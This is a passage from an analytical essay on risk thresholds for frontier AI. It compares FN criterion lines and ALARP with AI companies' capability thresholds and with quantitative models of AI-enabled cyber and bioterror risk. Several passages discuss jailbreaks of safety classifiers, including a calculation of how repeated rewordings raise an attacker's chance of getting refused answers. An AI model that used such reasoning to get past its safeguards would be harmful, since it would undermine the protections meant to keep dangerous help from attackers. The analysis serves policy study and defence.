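The verdicts can be unreasonable because they depend only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose the line is 0.01 / N and a plant has two possible designs. Design A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.5 in 10,000 per year. The limit for that size is 1 in 10,000, so A fails. Design B can have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and it passes because its curve exactly touches the line at each of those sizes. Yet B's expected deaths are 0.037 per year, compared with 0.015 for A, and a single accident at B can kill ten times as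 many people. Someone who gave extra weight to large accidents would think B even worse.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator groups hazards differently. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the line 1 / N. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years on average, and another has one that kills 100 people once every hundred years on average. Each system is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses them together, the limit should double to 2 / N, and the pair should be exactly at that limit too. But accidents that kill 10 or more people now have a frequency of 0.11 per year against a limit of 0.2, and those that kill 100 or more have a frequency of 0.01 against 0.02. The pair reaches at most 55% of its limit, so it could apparently add a lot more risk, although neither system has changed.

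Evans and Verlander propose that decision-makers minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst gives each size of accident a harm score, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, each of the two systems has 1 expected death per year and the pair has 2, so two systems at their limits are exactly at the limit when combined. A regulator who wants extra caution about large accidents can use a score that rises faster than the number of deaths, such as the square of that number.

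This rule has its own problems. Someone has to choose the scores, and HSE says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from cancer with one from another cause. A score that rises steeply with the number of deaths also makes the result depend on the least certain scenario. If analysts squared the number of deaths in each accident at the illustrative chemical site, the toxic cloud that kills 400 people would account for 87% of the total, although it is the least likely accident on the list.

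Defenders of criterion lines mostly accept the logic of the objections but argue that the lines are useful in practice. Jongejan doubts that anyone can derive them from a theory of rational choice, but still thinks they help to roughly balance risk against other interests. HSE says FN curves have proved helpful when people use them sensibly and "in the absence of much else".

Officials in both countries also use the lines to prompt closer scrutiny rather than to settle the decision. Dutch authorities can approve a site above the line, but they must justify any approval, even for a site below it. HSE calls risks above its point intolerable. However, its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, says HSE's policy is not to enforce cuts in purely societal risk. HSE asks operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily.

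This defence works for a line that only starts a discussion, because an official who looks at the whole curve can notice that design B is worse than design A. It is much weaker for a threshold that automatically blocks the release of an AI model, because developers would have a strong incentive to group or divide their models so that they pass. Evans and Verlander's sum is better for a binding limit, since regrouping does not change it. The developer should still publish the full curve, because the sum does not show how large the accidents could be.

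### Per model, per company or for the whole industry

An AI developer that adopts either kind of limit has to decide what the limit applies to. A limit for each model is the most convenient, because companies decide on releases one model at a time. But many models can each meet the limit while their combined risk grows, as with the ten small increases described earlier.

Jongejan found the same problem in the Dutch rule for transporting dangerous goods, which sets a limit for each kilometre of route. He compares two 25-kilometre routes. Every kilometre of the first just meets the limit, while one kilometre of the second exceeds it by a factor of five and the rest carry almost no risk. The first route passes and the second fails, although the first is more dangerous overall. Similarly, if the limit applied to each AI model, a developer with 25 models that all just meet it would pass, while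 a developer with one risky model and 24 harmless ones would fail.

A limit for each company would prevent this, but a company can also split up. Jongejan notes that the owner of a large Dutch site might meet the limit by dividing the site among smaller legal entities, each with its own allowance. At first the limit on individual risk discouraged this, because people at each new company counted as neighbours who needed protection from the other companies, and one of the companies would almost certainly have had to close. The government dropped that provision in 2004. An AI developer might get a similar advantage by moving a risky model to a subsidiary or licensing it to another firm, unless the rule counted the model's risk toward the limit of the company that trained it.

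An industry-wide limit most closely reflects the risk the public faces, but no developer can check alone whether the industry is meeting it. The most workable arrangement is probably for a public authority to set the limit and give each company a share to divide among its models.

### Dividing one allowance among developers

A Dutch engineering formula for this kind of division starts from a national limit. The expected number of deaths per year plus k standard deviations (a measure of how much the yearly number varies) may not exceed 100β, where β is smaller for risks that people do not choose and do not benefit from.

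Suppose M independent sites each have a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. For rare, large accidents, the expected number of deaths is small compared with the standard deviation, which is about N × √(Mp). The limit becomes k × N × √(Mp) = 100β, which gives p = (100β / k)² / (M × N²). The standard deviation therefore produces the slope of 2, and each site's allowed probability is inversely proportional to the number of sites.

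With k = 3 and β = 0.03, C is 1 / M. The TU Delft textbook notes that the Dutch line, where C = 0.001, matches about 1,000 sites. Applying that line to a single AI company therefore assumes that the industry has a thousand companies. With five companies, the formula would give each a limit of 0.2 / N², which is 200 times higher. At a million deaths, that limit is only 2 in 10 trillion per year, which is still too low to verify. The formula also assumes that sites fail independently, but AI companies may not, because a trick that gets past one company's filters could work on another's.

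Equal shares make sense only if the companies are similar. Jongejan argues that the authority should ideally divide the allowance according to the marginal cost of reducing risk, so that whoever can cut risk most cheaply cuts it most. He thinks this would be too complicated in practice and suggests using each party's share of the activity instead. His example divides a national line of 1.5 / N² for the transport of dangerous goods by road among six hypothetical routes. He weights the traffic by danger, so a tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas. A route with 36% of the weighted traffic gets 0.36 × 1.5 / N², or 0.54 / N².

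How the authority divides the allowance among developers could decide whether the AI model in the running example is released. Suppose the industry may add 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and has five developers. With equal shares, each may add 2 in 100,000, so a model that adds 3 in 100,000 fails. If the authority instead divides the allowance by use and the model's developer has 40% of the industry's customers, that developer may add 4 in 100,000 and the model passes.

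Shares based on use would let a company get a larger allowance by growing. They would also fail to reflect the risk from a model that has few users but is easy to misuse, so the authority would need something like Jongejan's adjustment for chlorine. Shares based on cost would not reward growth, but they would depend on figures that companies have good reason to exaggerate. Whatever the method, the authority should hold back part of the allowance for new companies and for developers it cannot control.

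*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar budget inside a single AI system, with separate maximum risks for its data, hardware and models. It points out that checking only the total can miss a part that exceeds its maximum, because unused budget elsewhere offsets the excess. Across an industry, the more serious problem is the opposite one, that the total can be too high even though each company says it is within its share. Nobody will notice this unless someone adds up the companies' estimates.

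The estimates must also use a common baseline, instead of the varied ones that Ziosi and colleagues found. If five models would be equally useful to an attacker, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk beyond that of the other four. The authority would have to measure the industry's risk against a world without any of these models and then divide the total among the developers.

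### When there is no largest accident

The FN curve for a chemical plant ends at the number of people within the plant's reach, but an engineered pathogen could spread around the world, so its curve has no obvious end short of the whole human population. With a slope of 1, the expected deaths that a line permits also depend on where the curve ends, because each tenfold extension adds about 2.3 × C. For the line through the British point, the total is 0.14 deaths per year if the curve stops at a million deaths and 0.23 if it continues to eight billion. A slope of 2 avoids this problem because the total never exceeds about 1.6 × C, but its limits for the largest disasters are the hardest to check.

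A developer could adopt a vertical cut-off by promising not to release any model that might contribute to more than, say, a million deaths. Taken literally, this promise would rule out every model, because no developer can prove that the probability is zero.

The developer could also put all disasters above a million deaths into one class with a single limit. Analysts would no longer have to estimate whether a disaster would kill ten million people or a billion, which they can hardly do anyway. But the rule would treat an epidemic that kills two million people and human extinction as equally bad, and many people think extinction is far worse because it would also prevent all future generations.

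Both approaches still require someone to estimate a tiny probability. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compares safety limits from many industries, argues that people accept probabilities of human extinction from AI that are far above the limits protecting individual lives. But it also warns of regulation that demands "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". That concern is reasonable for any limit near 1 in 100 million, because a company could meet such a limit only by trusting its own risk model completely.

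It would be more honest to end the numeric line at the largest disaster for which evidence can still affect the estimate. A developer might use a numeric limit for attacks that kill up to 100,000 people. If a model could help with a larger attack, the developer would withhold it until specified safeguards were in place, whatever the calculated probability.

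## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Most leading AI companies already have such rules, based on capability thresholds, for their worst hazards. A company builds each rule in five stages. Its staff start with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause a disaster and what stops them today. In a common scenario, a small group with some scientific training wants to spread a known pathogen but lacks the practical knowledge to grow it. The staff then define the capability threshold, which is the ability that would remove this obstacle. They can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose tests that stand in for the ability, such as questions about laboratory problems, or attack plans that experts grade. Next, they pick the test result that will trigger the rule. Finally, they list the safeguards that must be ready before release, or in some cases before training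 continues.

The link between the test and the ability is often weak. In the invented example from earlier, 40% of untrained participants wrote a workable plan with the model's help, but some of them would still fail in a laboratory. A score can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that some tests in its first year of testing left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

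### One row of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, one column lists the company's own plans and another lists the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

The first row covers chemical and biological weapons that are already known. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The wording describes the attackers fairly precisely but doesn't define how much help is "significant".

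Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance, so this row has no trigger. An outsider who knew all of a model's test scores could not tell from the policy whether the model had reached the threshold.

The company's own column is more concrete. Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve the protections it already uses for such models:

- Classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, and they must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first set.
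- Access controls let trusted users obtain exemptions from the classifiers.
- Staff and outside testers keep searching for jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards.
- Security controls protect the model's weights.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how well it searches for jailbreaks. It runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding them, and it set itself the goal of building an internal method at least as good as the hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026, after staff compared an automated system with the bounties that Anthropic ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This is useful evidence that the company can find jailbreaks before attackers do, but it doesn't show what fraction of determined attackers would still get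 through, which is needed for a risk estimate.

In the industry column, Anthropic sets a standard for the result instead of listing controls. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get around the safeguards for long, as well as precautions against opportunistic theft. It expects to meet the standard itself but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

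The standard here uses the word "significantly" instead of a risk threshold. In the invented example, the yearly probability of an attack without the model is 1 in 10,000, and the model with its safeguards adds 3 in 100,000. The increase sounds significant when expressed as 30%, but not when expressed as 0.003 percentage points. A developer and a reviewer could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the developer had met the standard.

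The gap between the two columns is much wider in the next row, which covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that the industry use safeguards that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to defeat reliably. It thinks this probably means security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those in the first row, extended to more kinds of request. In 2025 it had narrowed the security part of those protections, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic could therefore keep its own promises without meeting the standard it recommends for the industry.

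### Weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Each report must include a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board and the trustees must also approve it if marginal risk plays a major role.

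In cases that rest on marginal risk, the company must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how much the comparison affected its conclusion. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. These rules make it harder to hide a high total risk behind a small increase, but they do not limit the total risk.

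A risk-benefit determination is also more permissive than the British scheme, in which benefits do not normally justify an intolerable risk. Under Anthropic's rule, very large benefits could justify a very large risk. The company estimates both the risk and the benefit, and the policy does not specify how much benefit justifies a given risk.

Outsiders have a limited role in checking the result. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if the trustees request one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

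### Why Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, included a commitment to pause, which the company has since dropped. Anthropic now says this promise ignored a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. The total danger depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This might make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

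The reasoning is sound but limited. In the invented example, if rival models stayed on sale, withholding the model would lower the yearly probability of an attack by only 0.5 in 10,000, rather than by 3 in 10,000. Candour also has some value, because a promise that executives would break under pressure may mislead governments into thinking the problem is under control.

But every leading developer can make the same calculation about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. The calculation also depends on a forecast of what rivals will do, made by a company with a commercial interest in the result. An unconditional promise also gave rivals a reason to believe that at least one competitor would stop if they did, and the new policy mostly gives that up. The change affects more than one company because, as Williams and Freund note, policies of this kind have served as a foundation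 for laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic tries to keep some of this value through two conditional promises to delay, but both cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research, not by their danger as weapons advisers. If the invented model gave excellent advice on pathogens but could not replace the company's researchers, neither promise would apply to it, even if Anthropic had a clear lead over every rival. The company would still have to maintain its existing protections against biological misuse, which is why that first row matters.

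Anthropic's third promise about competitors is to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard that a rival adopts, if Anthropic can do so at similar cost. This is closer to British practice, because it resembles HSE's use of good practice as a minimum standard, but Anthropic does not promise to delay anything until it has caught up.

Collective action problems are a strong argument for a rule that binds everyone, and Anthropic accepts this. It writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

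### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria, two of which are that there is a plausible route to severe harm and that nobody could already cause the harm in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

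OpenAI's High threshold in biology is close to Anthropic's first row. A model reaches it if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI has not specified what safeguards would be enough for such a model, and its policy is to halt further development until it has.

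Measuring a model's help against a fixed 2021 baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem described earlier, because each assessment counts all the improvement since 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best rival model on sale, a series of small improvements could pass one after another.

However, OpenAI's framework lets rivals' releases affect which safeguards a model needs. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if another lab had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had said it would not release anything above "medium" risk. To relax its safeguards under the framework, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain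 more protective than the rival.

These conditions, especially the duty to announce the change, are stricter than a right to copy competitors. But the least careful developer still influences the standard for everyone else, since a careless company can remain more protective than a very careless rival.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to Anthropic's "strong argument", although Anthropic at least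 describes the conclusion the argument has to support.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, whereas severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The minimum number of deaths is at least 20 times lower in the new document, yet its upper two biological tiers have the same descriptions as High and Critical in the old one. OpenAI evidently did not derive these capability thresholds from a limit on either level of harm.

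The newer document explains more clearly how OpenAI uses test results to reach a decision. Staff choose in advance the scores that may indicate a new tier. Because the tests measure proxies for the risk, a model that reaches such a score has not necessarily reached the threshold. Staff therefore also consider expert testing and the quality of the evidence before they make an overall judgment. They treat a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, because users may find better ways to get results from it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible safety margin, and it puts some of the burden of uncertainty on the company.

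OpenAI also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI does not put a number on "acceptable", so this is not a quantitative risk threshold.

Both OpenAI documents may soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed an approach that went beyond the *Preparedness Framework*. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on their most advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic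 is similarly planning a policy on the speed of research to go with its rules for individual models.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the first biological level describes a model that helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines probability with severity, as a risk limit does, but Google DeepMind does not say how much expected harm counts as severe.

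The company sets alert thresholds for its tests so that staff get a warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches that level, staff write a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate), which an internal body must approve before general release.

Google DeepMind's policy has also depended on rivals. In the February 2025 version, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. OpenAI's clause is narrower, since it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model and only under certain conditions. Anthropic's current policy falls between the two, setting a fixed minimum for biological misuse but making few firm promises beyond it.

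### Policies with numbers in them

A few policies contain numeric triggers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are dangerous requests it should refuse. xAI also said a model could lie at most half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

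The answer rate measures how well the safeguards work on a particular list of questions. It doesn't measure the model's knowledge or the probability of harm. A model with no knowledge of pathogens could fail by answering too many questions, even if it answered them badly, and a model with extensive knowledge could pass by refusing to answer.

The same answer rate can also pose very different risks, depending on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs answers to ten restricted questions and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. If the attacker can ask each question only once, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1 in 10 trillion. If the attacker can try 50 rewordings of each question, the chance of getting any one answer rises to 92%, and the chance of getting all ten is about 45%. Whether the company notices and bans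 people who keep trying therefore matters far more than whether the rate is 4% or 6%.

The answer rate also depends on which questions testers choose. A model that answers 8 out of 100 restricted queries fails xAI's test. If testers add 100 crude requests that the model always refuses, its rate falls to 4% and it passes, although it is no safer.

Anthropic and OpenAI use numbers in their thresholds for a different hazard, the automation of AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling would mean an 81-fold improvement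 in a year. One criterion for OpenAI's Critical threshold is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

These triggers are definite enough for a reviewer to check, at least in principle. But they measure speed and cost, so someone still has to judge how much danger a given speed or cost brings.

### How the published frameworks score

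In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in older industries. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four areas: how the company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

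The criteria distinguish three standards for risk tolerance. A company can describe in words what it will not accept, attach probabilities to described scenarios, or give numbers for both severity and probability. Only the last is fully quantitative, and it corresponds to the risk threshold defined at the start. The researchers found that companies generally failed to set quantitative tolerances, rarely specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, and rarely looked systematically for risks they had not thought of.

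The scores measure what companies write more than what they do. A company can write a good framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never wrote down. SaferAI also favours quantitative risk management, so policies that resemble a nuclear regulator's score higher under its criteria. Someone who thinks quantifying AI risk is meaningless would give less weight to a low score. But the finding about missing tolerances does not depend on that dispute, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a numerical tolerance. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published new documents since then, and neither has added one.

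### Capability thresholds, ALARP and FN limits compared

The older approaches limit different quantities, so a company cannot simply replace one with another:

| | Capability threshold | ALARP | FN limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | What a model can do before its developer must add safeguards | The risk that remains after all reasonably practicable measures | The yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people |
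| Evidence needed | Tests of the model and expert judgment about what they mean | The cost of each possible measure and how much it would reduce risk | A frequency and a number of deaths for every important scenario |
| Treatment of cost | Absent from the threshold, but executives may weigh it when they decide | An operator may refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate | Absent from the line, but officials may weigh it when they decide |
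| Effect of many developers | Each model can pass while the total risk grows, and some companies may relax safeguards if rivals do | Each operator answers for its own risk, but the total can still grow | An authority can set one limit for the industry and divide it |
| Burden of proof | Usually on a company's staff, who must persuade their own executives | On the operator, who must persuade a regulator or court | On whoever presents the curve, with officials judging the result |

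The differences in burden of proof come mostly from the law. A government could require companies to prove to a regulator that a model is below a capability threshold, and a company could adopt an FN limit that nobody enforces. The differences in evidence are harder to remove, because each rule limits a different quantity.

### What a capability threshold can and cannot detect

A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk estimate, and it lets staff test for danger during training, before anyone outside the company has used the model and before any accident has happened. If safeguards against a capability take a year to build, a later warning may come too late.

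This advantage shrinks as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Thresholds are easiest to test while models are far below them, and staff depend more on judgment as models get close, when the decision matters most.

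A more basic problem is that testing a model doesn't measure how many attackers can use it. In the invented example, suppose 20 groups a year would attempt an attack with the model, and it raises each group's chance of success by 1.5 in 100,000, which together makes up the added risk of 3 in 10,000. If identity checks keep out all but two of the groups, the added risk falls to 3 in 100,000, but the model's test score is still 40%.

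Suppose a second model scores 25%, below the invented policy's trigger of 30%. Search engine users scored 10%, so this model improves results by half as much as the first. If the help it gives real attackers is also half as great, it adds 0.75 in 100,000 to each group's chance. But its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and 100 groups use them. The added risk is 7.5 in 10,000, two and a half times that of the first model without safeguards, yet the policy requires safeguards only for the first model.

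A company can partly correct for this by setting a lower trigger in its policy for models it plans to publish, since it cannot add filters or ban users later. To set that trigger, it has to estimate how many more attackers would gain access.

Capability thresholds also give little guidance on how much protection is enough. Adding a filter or securing the weights does not change what the underlying model can do, so the model remains above the threshold however good the safeguards are. The company has to judge the safeguards by another standard, such as Anthropic's "strong argument" or OpenAI's "acceptable levels". Both are judgments about residual risk, so the company still needs the risk estimate that a capability threshold seemed to avoid.

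Companies could keep their capability thresholds as early warnings and make this second judgment explicit. For example, Anthropic could leave the threshold in its first row unchanged and replace "significantly more likely" with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the added probability of an attack. Staff would still use tests to decide when a model needed safeguards. To release it, they would have to defend an estimate of the remaining risk, and a reviewer would know what result counted as failure.

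## Estimating the risk an AI model adds

Analysts have produced such estimates in several ways. Some build a risk model and multiply the probabilities along the chain from the AI model to the harm. Others ask a panel of forecasters how likely the harm is. Anthropic writes structured arguments that end in a verbal rating, such as "low". All these methods rely heavily on expert judgement, but some make it much easier to check than others.

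### From test scores to expected damage

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the companies' frameworks, started with cyberattacks because cybersecurity already had standard tests for AI models and standard lists of the steps in an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a scenario in which a gang sends carefully targeted fake emails to staff at a large US company, installs malware, gains administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six components. Some are quantities, and the rest are probabilities that each assume the gang completed the earlier steps. The researchers asked experts how one component would change with an AI model's results on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

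Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built full risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

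To estimate the probability of success, they split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each estimated assuming the previous step worked. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For example, a ten-step attack with an 80% chance of success at each step works 11% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 90%, the attack would work 35% of the time.

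The estimates use test results from two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, experts estimated the value of a factor if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and all the easier ones. An analyst can then find the hardest of these tasks that a new model solves and use the estimates for that task.

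The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. This kind of repeated, structured questioning is called a Delphi study. A single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, which was so much work that the human panel covered only ransomware attacks on small companies.

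The experts' answers are combined using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Each run uses only one expert's ranges so that an optimist's low guesses don't cancel out a pessimist's high ones.

### How wide the ranges are

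A single input can require a lot of judgement, as one from the ransomware model shows. Murray and colleagues wanted the number of gangs of about ten people that attacked small companies by a particular method before AI gave them any useful help. They guessed that the main ransomware services had about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out the attacks, and that 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attacked small companies, that 40% of the gangs attacking small companies both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both broke in through a software flaw. This left about 10 gangs. More cautious and more generous guesses gave a range from 1 to 40.

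Estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts per year were 150 based on the staff time an attack takes, 350 based on records of past successes, and 400 based on how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

They put the success rate at about 10%, so the central figures imply 10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year. Multiplying the low ends gives 7.5 and multiplying the high ends gives 2,000, but both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results would span a factor of about 60. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the damage per attack or the effect of AI. The errors also may not be independent, because the figure of 350 attempts came from dividing past successes by the same 10% success rate. An error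 in that rate would also affect the number of attempts.

Including AI makes the risk estimates more uncertain. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Their estimates of total risk were so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the results. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

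For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to simulate five invented experts. One cybersecurity expert checked all the model's estimates of AI's effect for implausible values, and the researchers compared the model's estimates for the ransomware scenario with the human panel's. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and some of its estimates of the total increase in risk were less than a tenth of the panel's.

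Using these simulated experts, Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. They attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, and removing the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average. Some of the apparent fall in risk therefore came only from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

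The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the tenfold gap between human and simulated experts is reason enough not to. Their models also assume that attackers get around all safeguards, so the results estimate inherent risk rather than the residual risk that a release decision depends on. Once an AI model solves the hardest test task, every stronger model gets the same risk estimate.

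The models work well for finding where people disagree. If two experts reach different totals, they can compare their answers factor by factor to see whether they disagree about the number of gangs or the chance of getting past a company's defences.

### Bayesian networks

SaferAI's risk models are Bayesian networks, in which each node is an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. The benchmark score is at the top of the network, with arrows to the steps and quantities it affects, and these lead to the total.

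In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Krystal Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley propose using such networks to judge how close an AI model is to a risk threshold. Their sample network for phishing includes nodes for the AI model's command of language and for email filters, and it ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. A smaller version shows how the calculation works. The click rates below come from an experiment that they cite, and the other numbers are illustrative:

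- With AI, 80% of an attacker's messages are as good as an expert's. Without AI, 20% are.
- The company's filter lets through half of the expert-quality messages and a fifth of the ordinary ones.
- Employees click on 54% of the expert-quality messages they receive and 12% of the ordinary ones.

With AI, the chance that a message gets a click is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.12, or about 22%. Without AI it is about 7%, so AI triples the attacker's success rate. If the company installs a filter that lets through only a tenth of the expert-quality messages, the rate with AI falls to about 5%, below the 7% rate without AI under the old filter. Analysts can also work backwards from a click. If an employee clicked on a message from an attacker using AI while the old filter was in place, there is a 98% chance that the message was of expert quality.

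Jackson and colleagues argue that these networks suit fields with little data, because analysts can combine experiments, incident reports and expert opinion, and update the result when new evidence arrives. They cite earlier uses for ship collisions and chemical accidents. Where there is no data, however, a network's output is only expert opinion, better organised.

The Berkeley networks are illustrations, and the paper gives no estimate of the actual risk. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, which is what a company would most need. They suggest a good check, which is to give the network only data from before a known attack and see whether it would have predicted the attack. A network that passed would deserve more trust than one that experts merely found plausible.

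There is much less data on biological attacks than on cyberattacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses test results to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. In its main scenario, AI increases the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to the report's, though all the ranges were wide. This agreement is only weak support for the estimates, because people who review a finished model tend to stay close to its numbers.

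### The 2025 epidemic forecast

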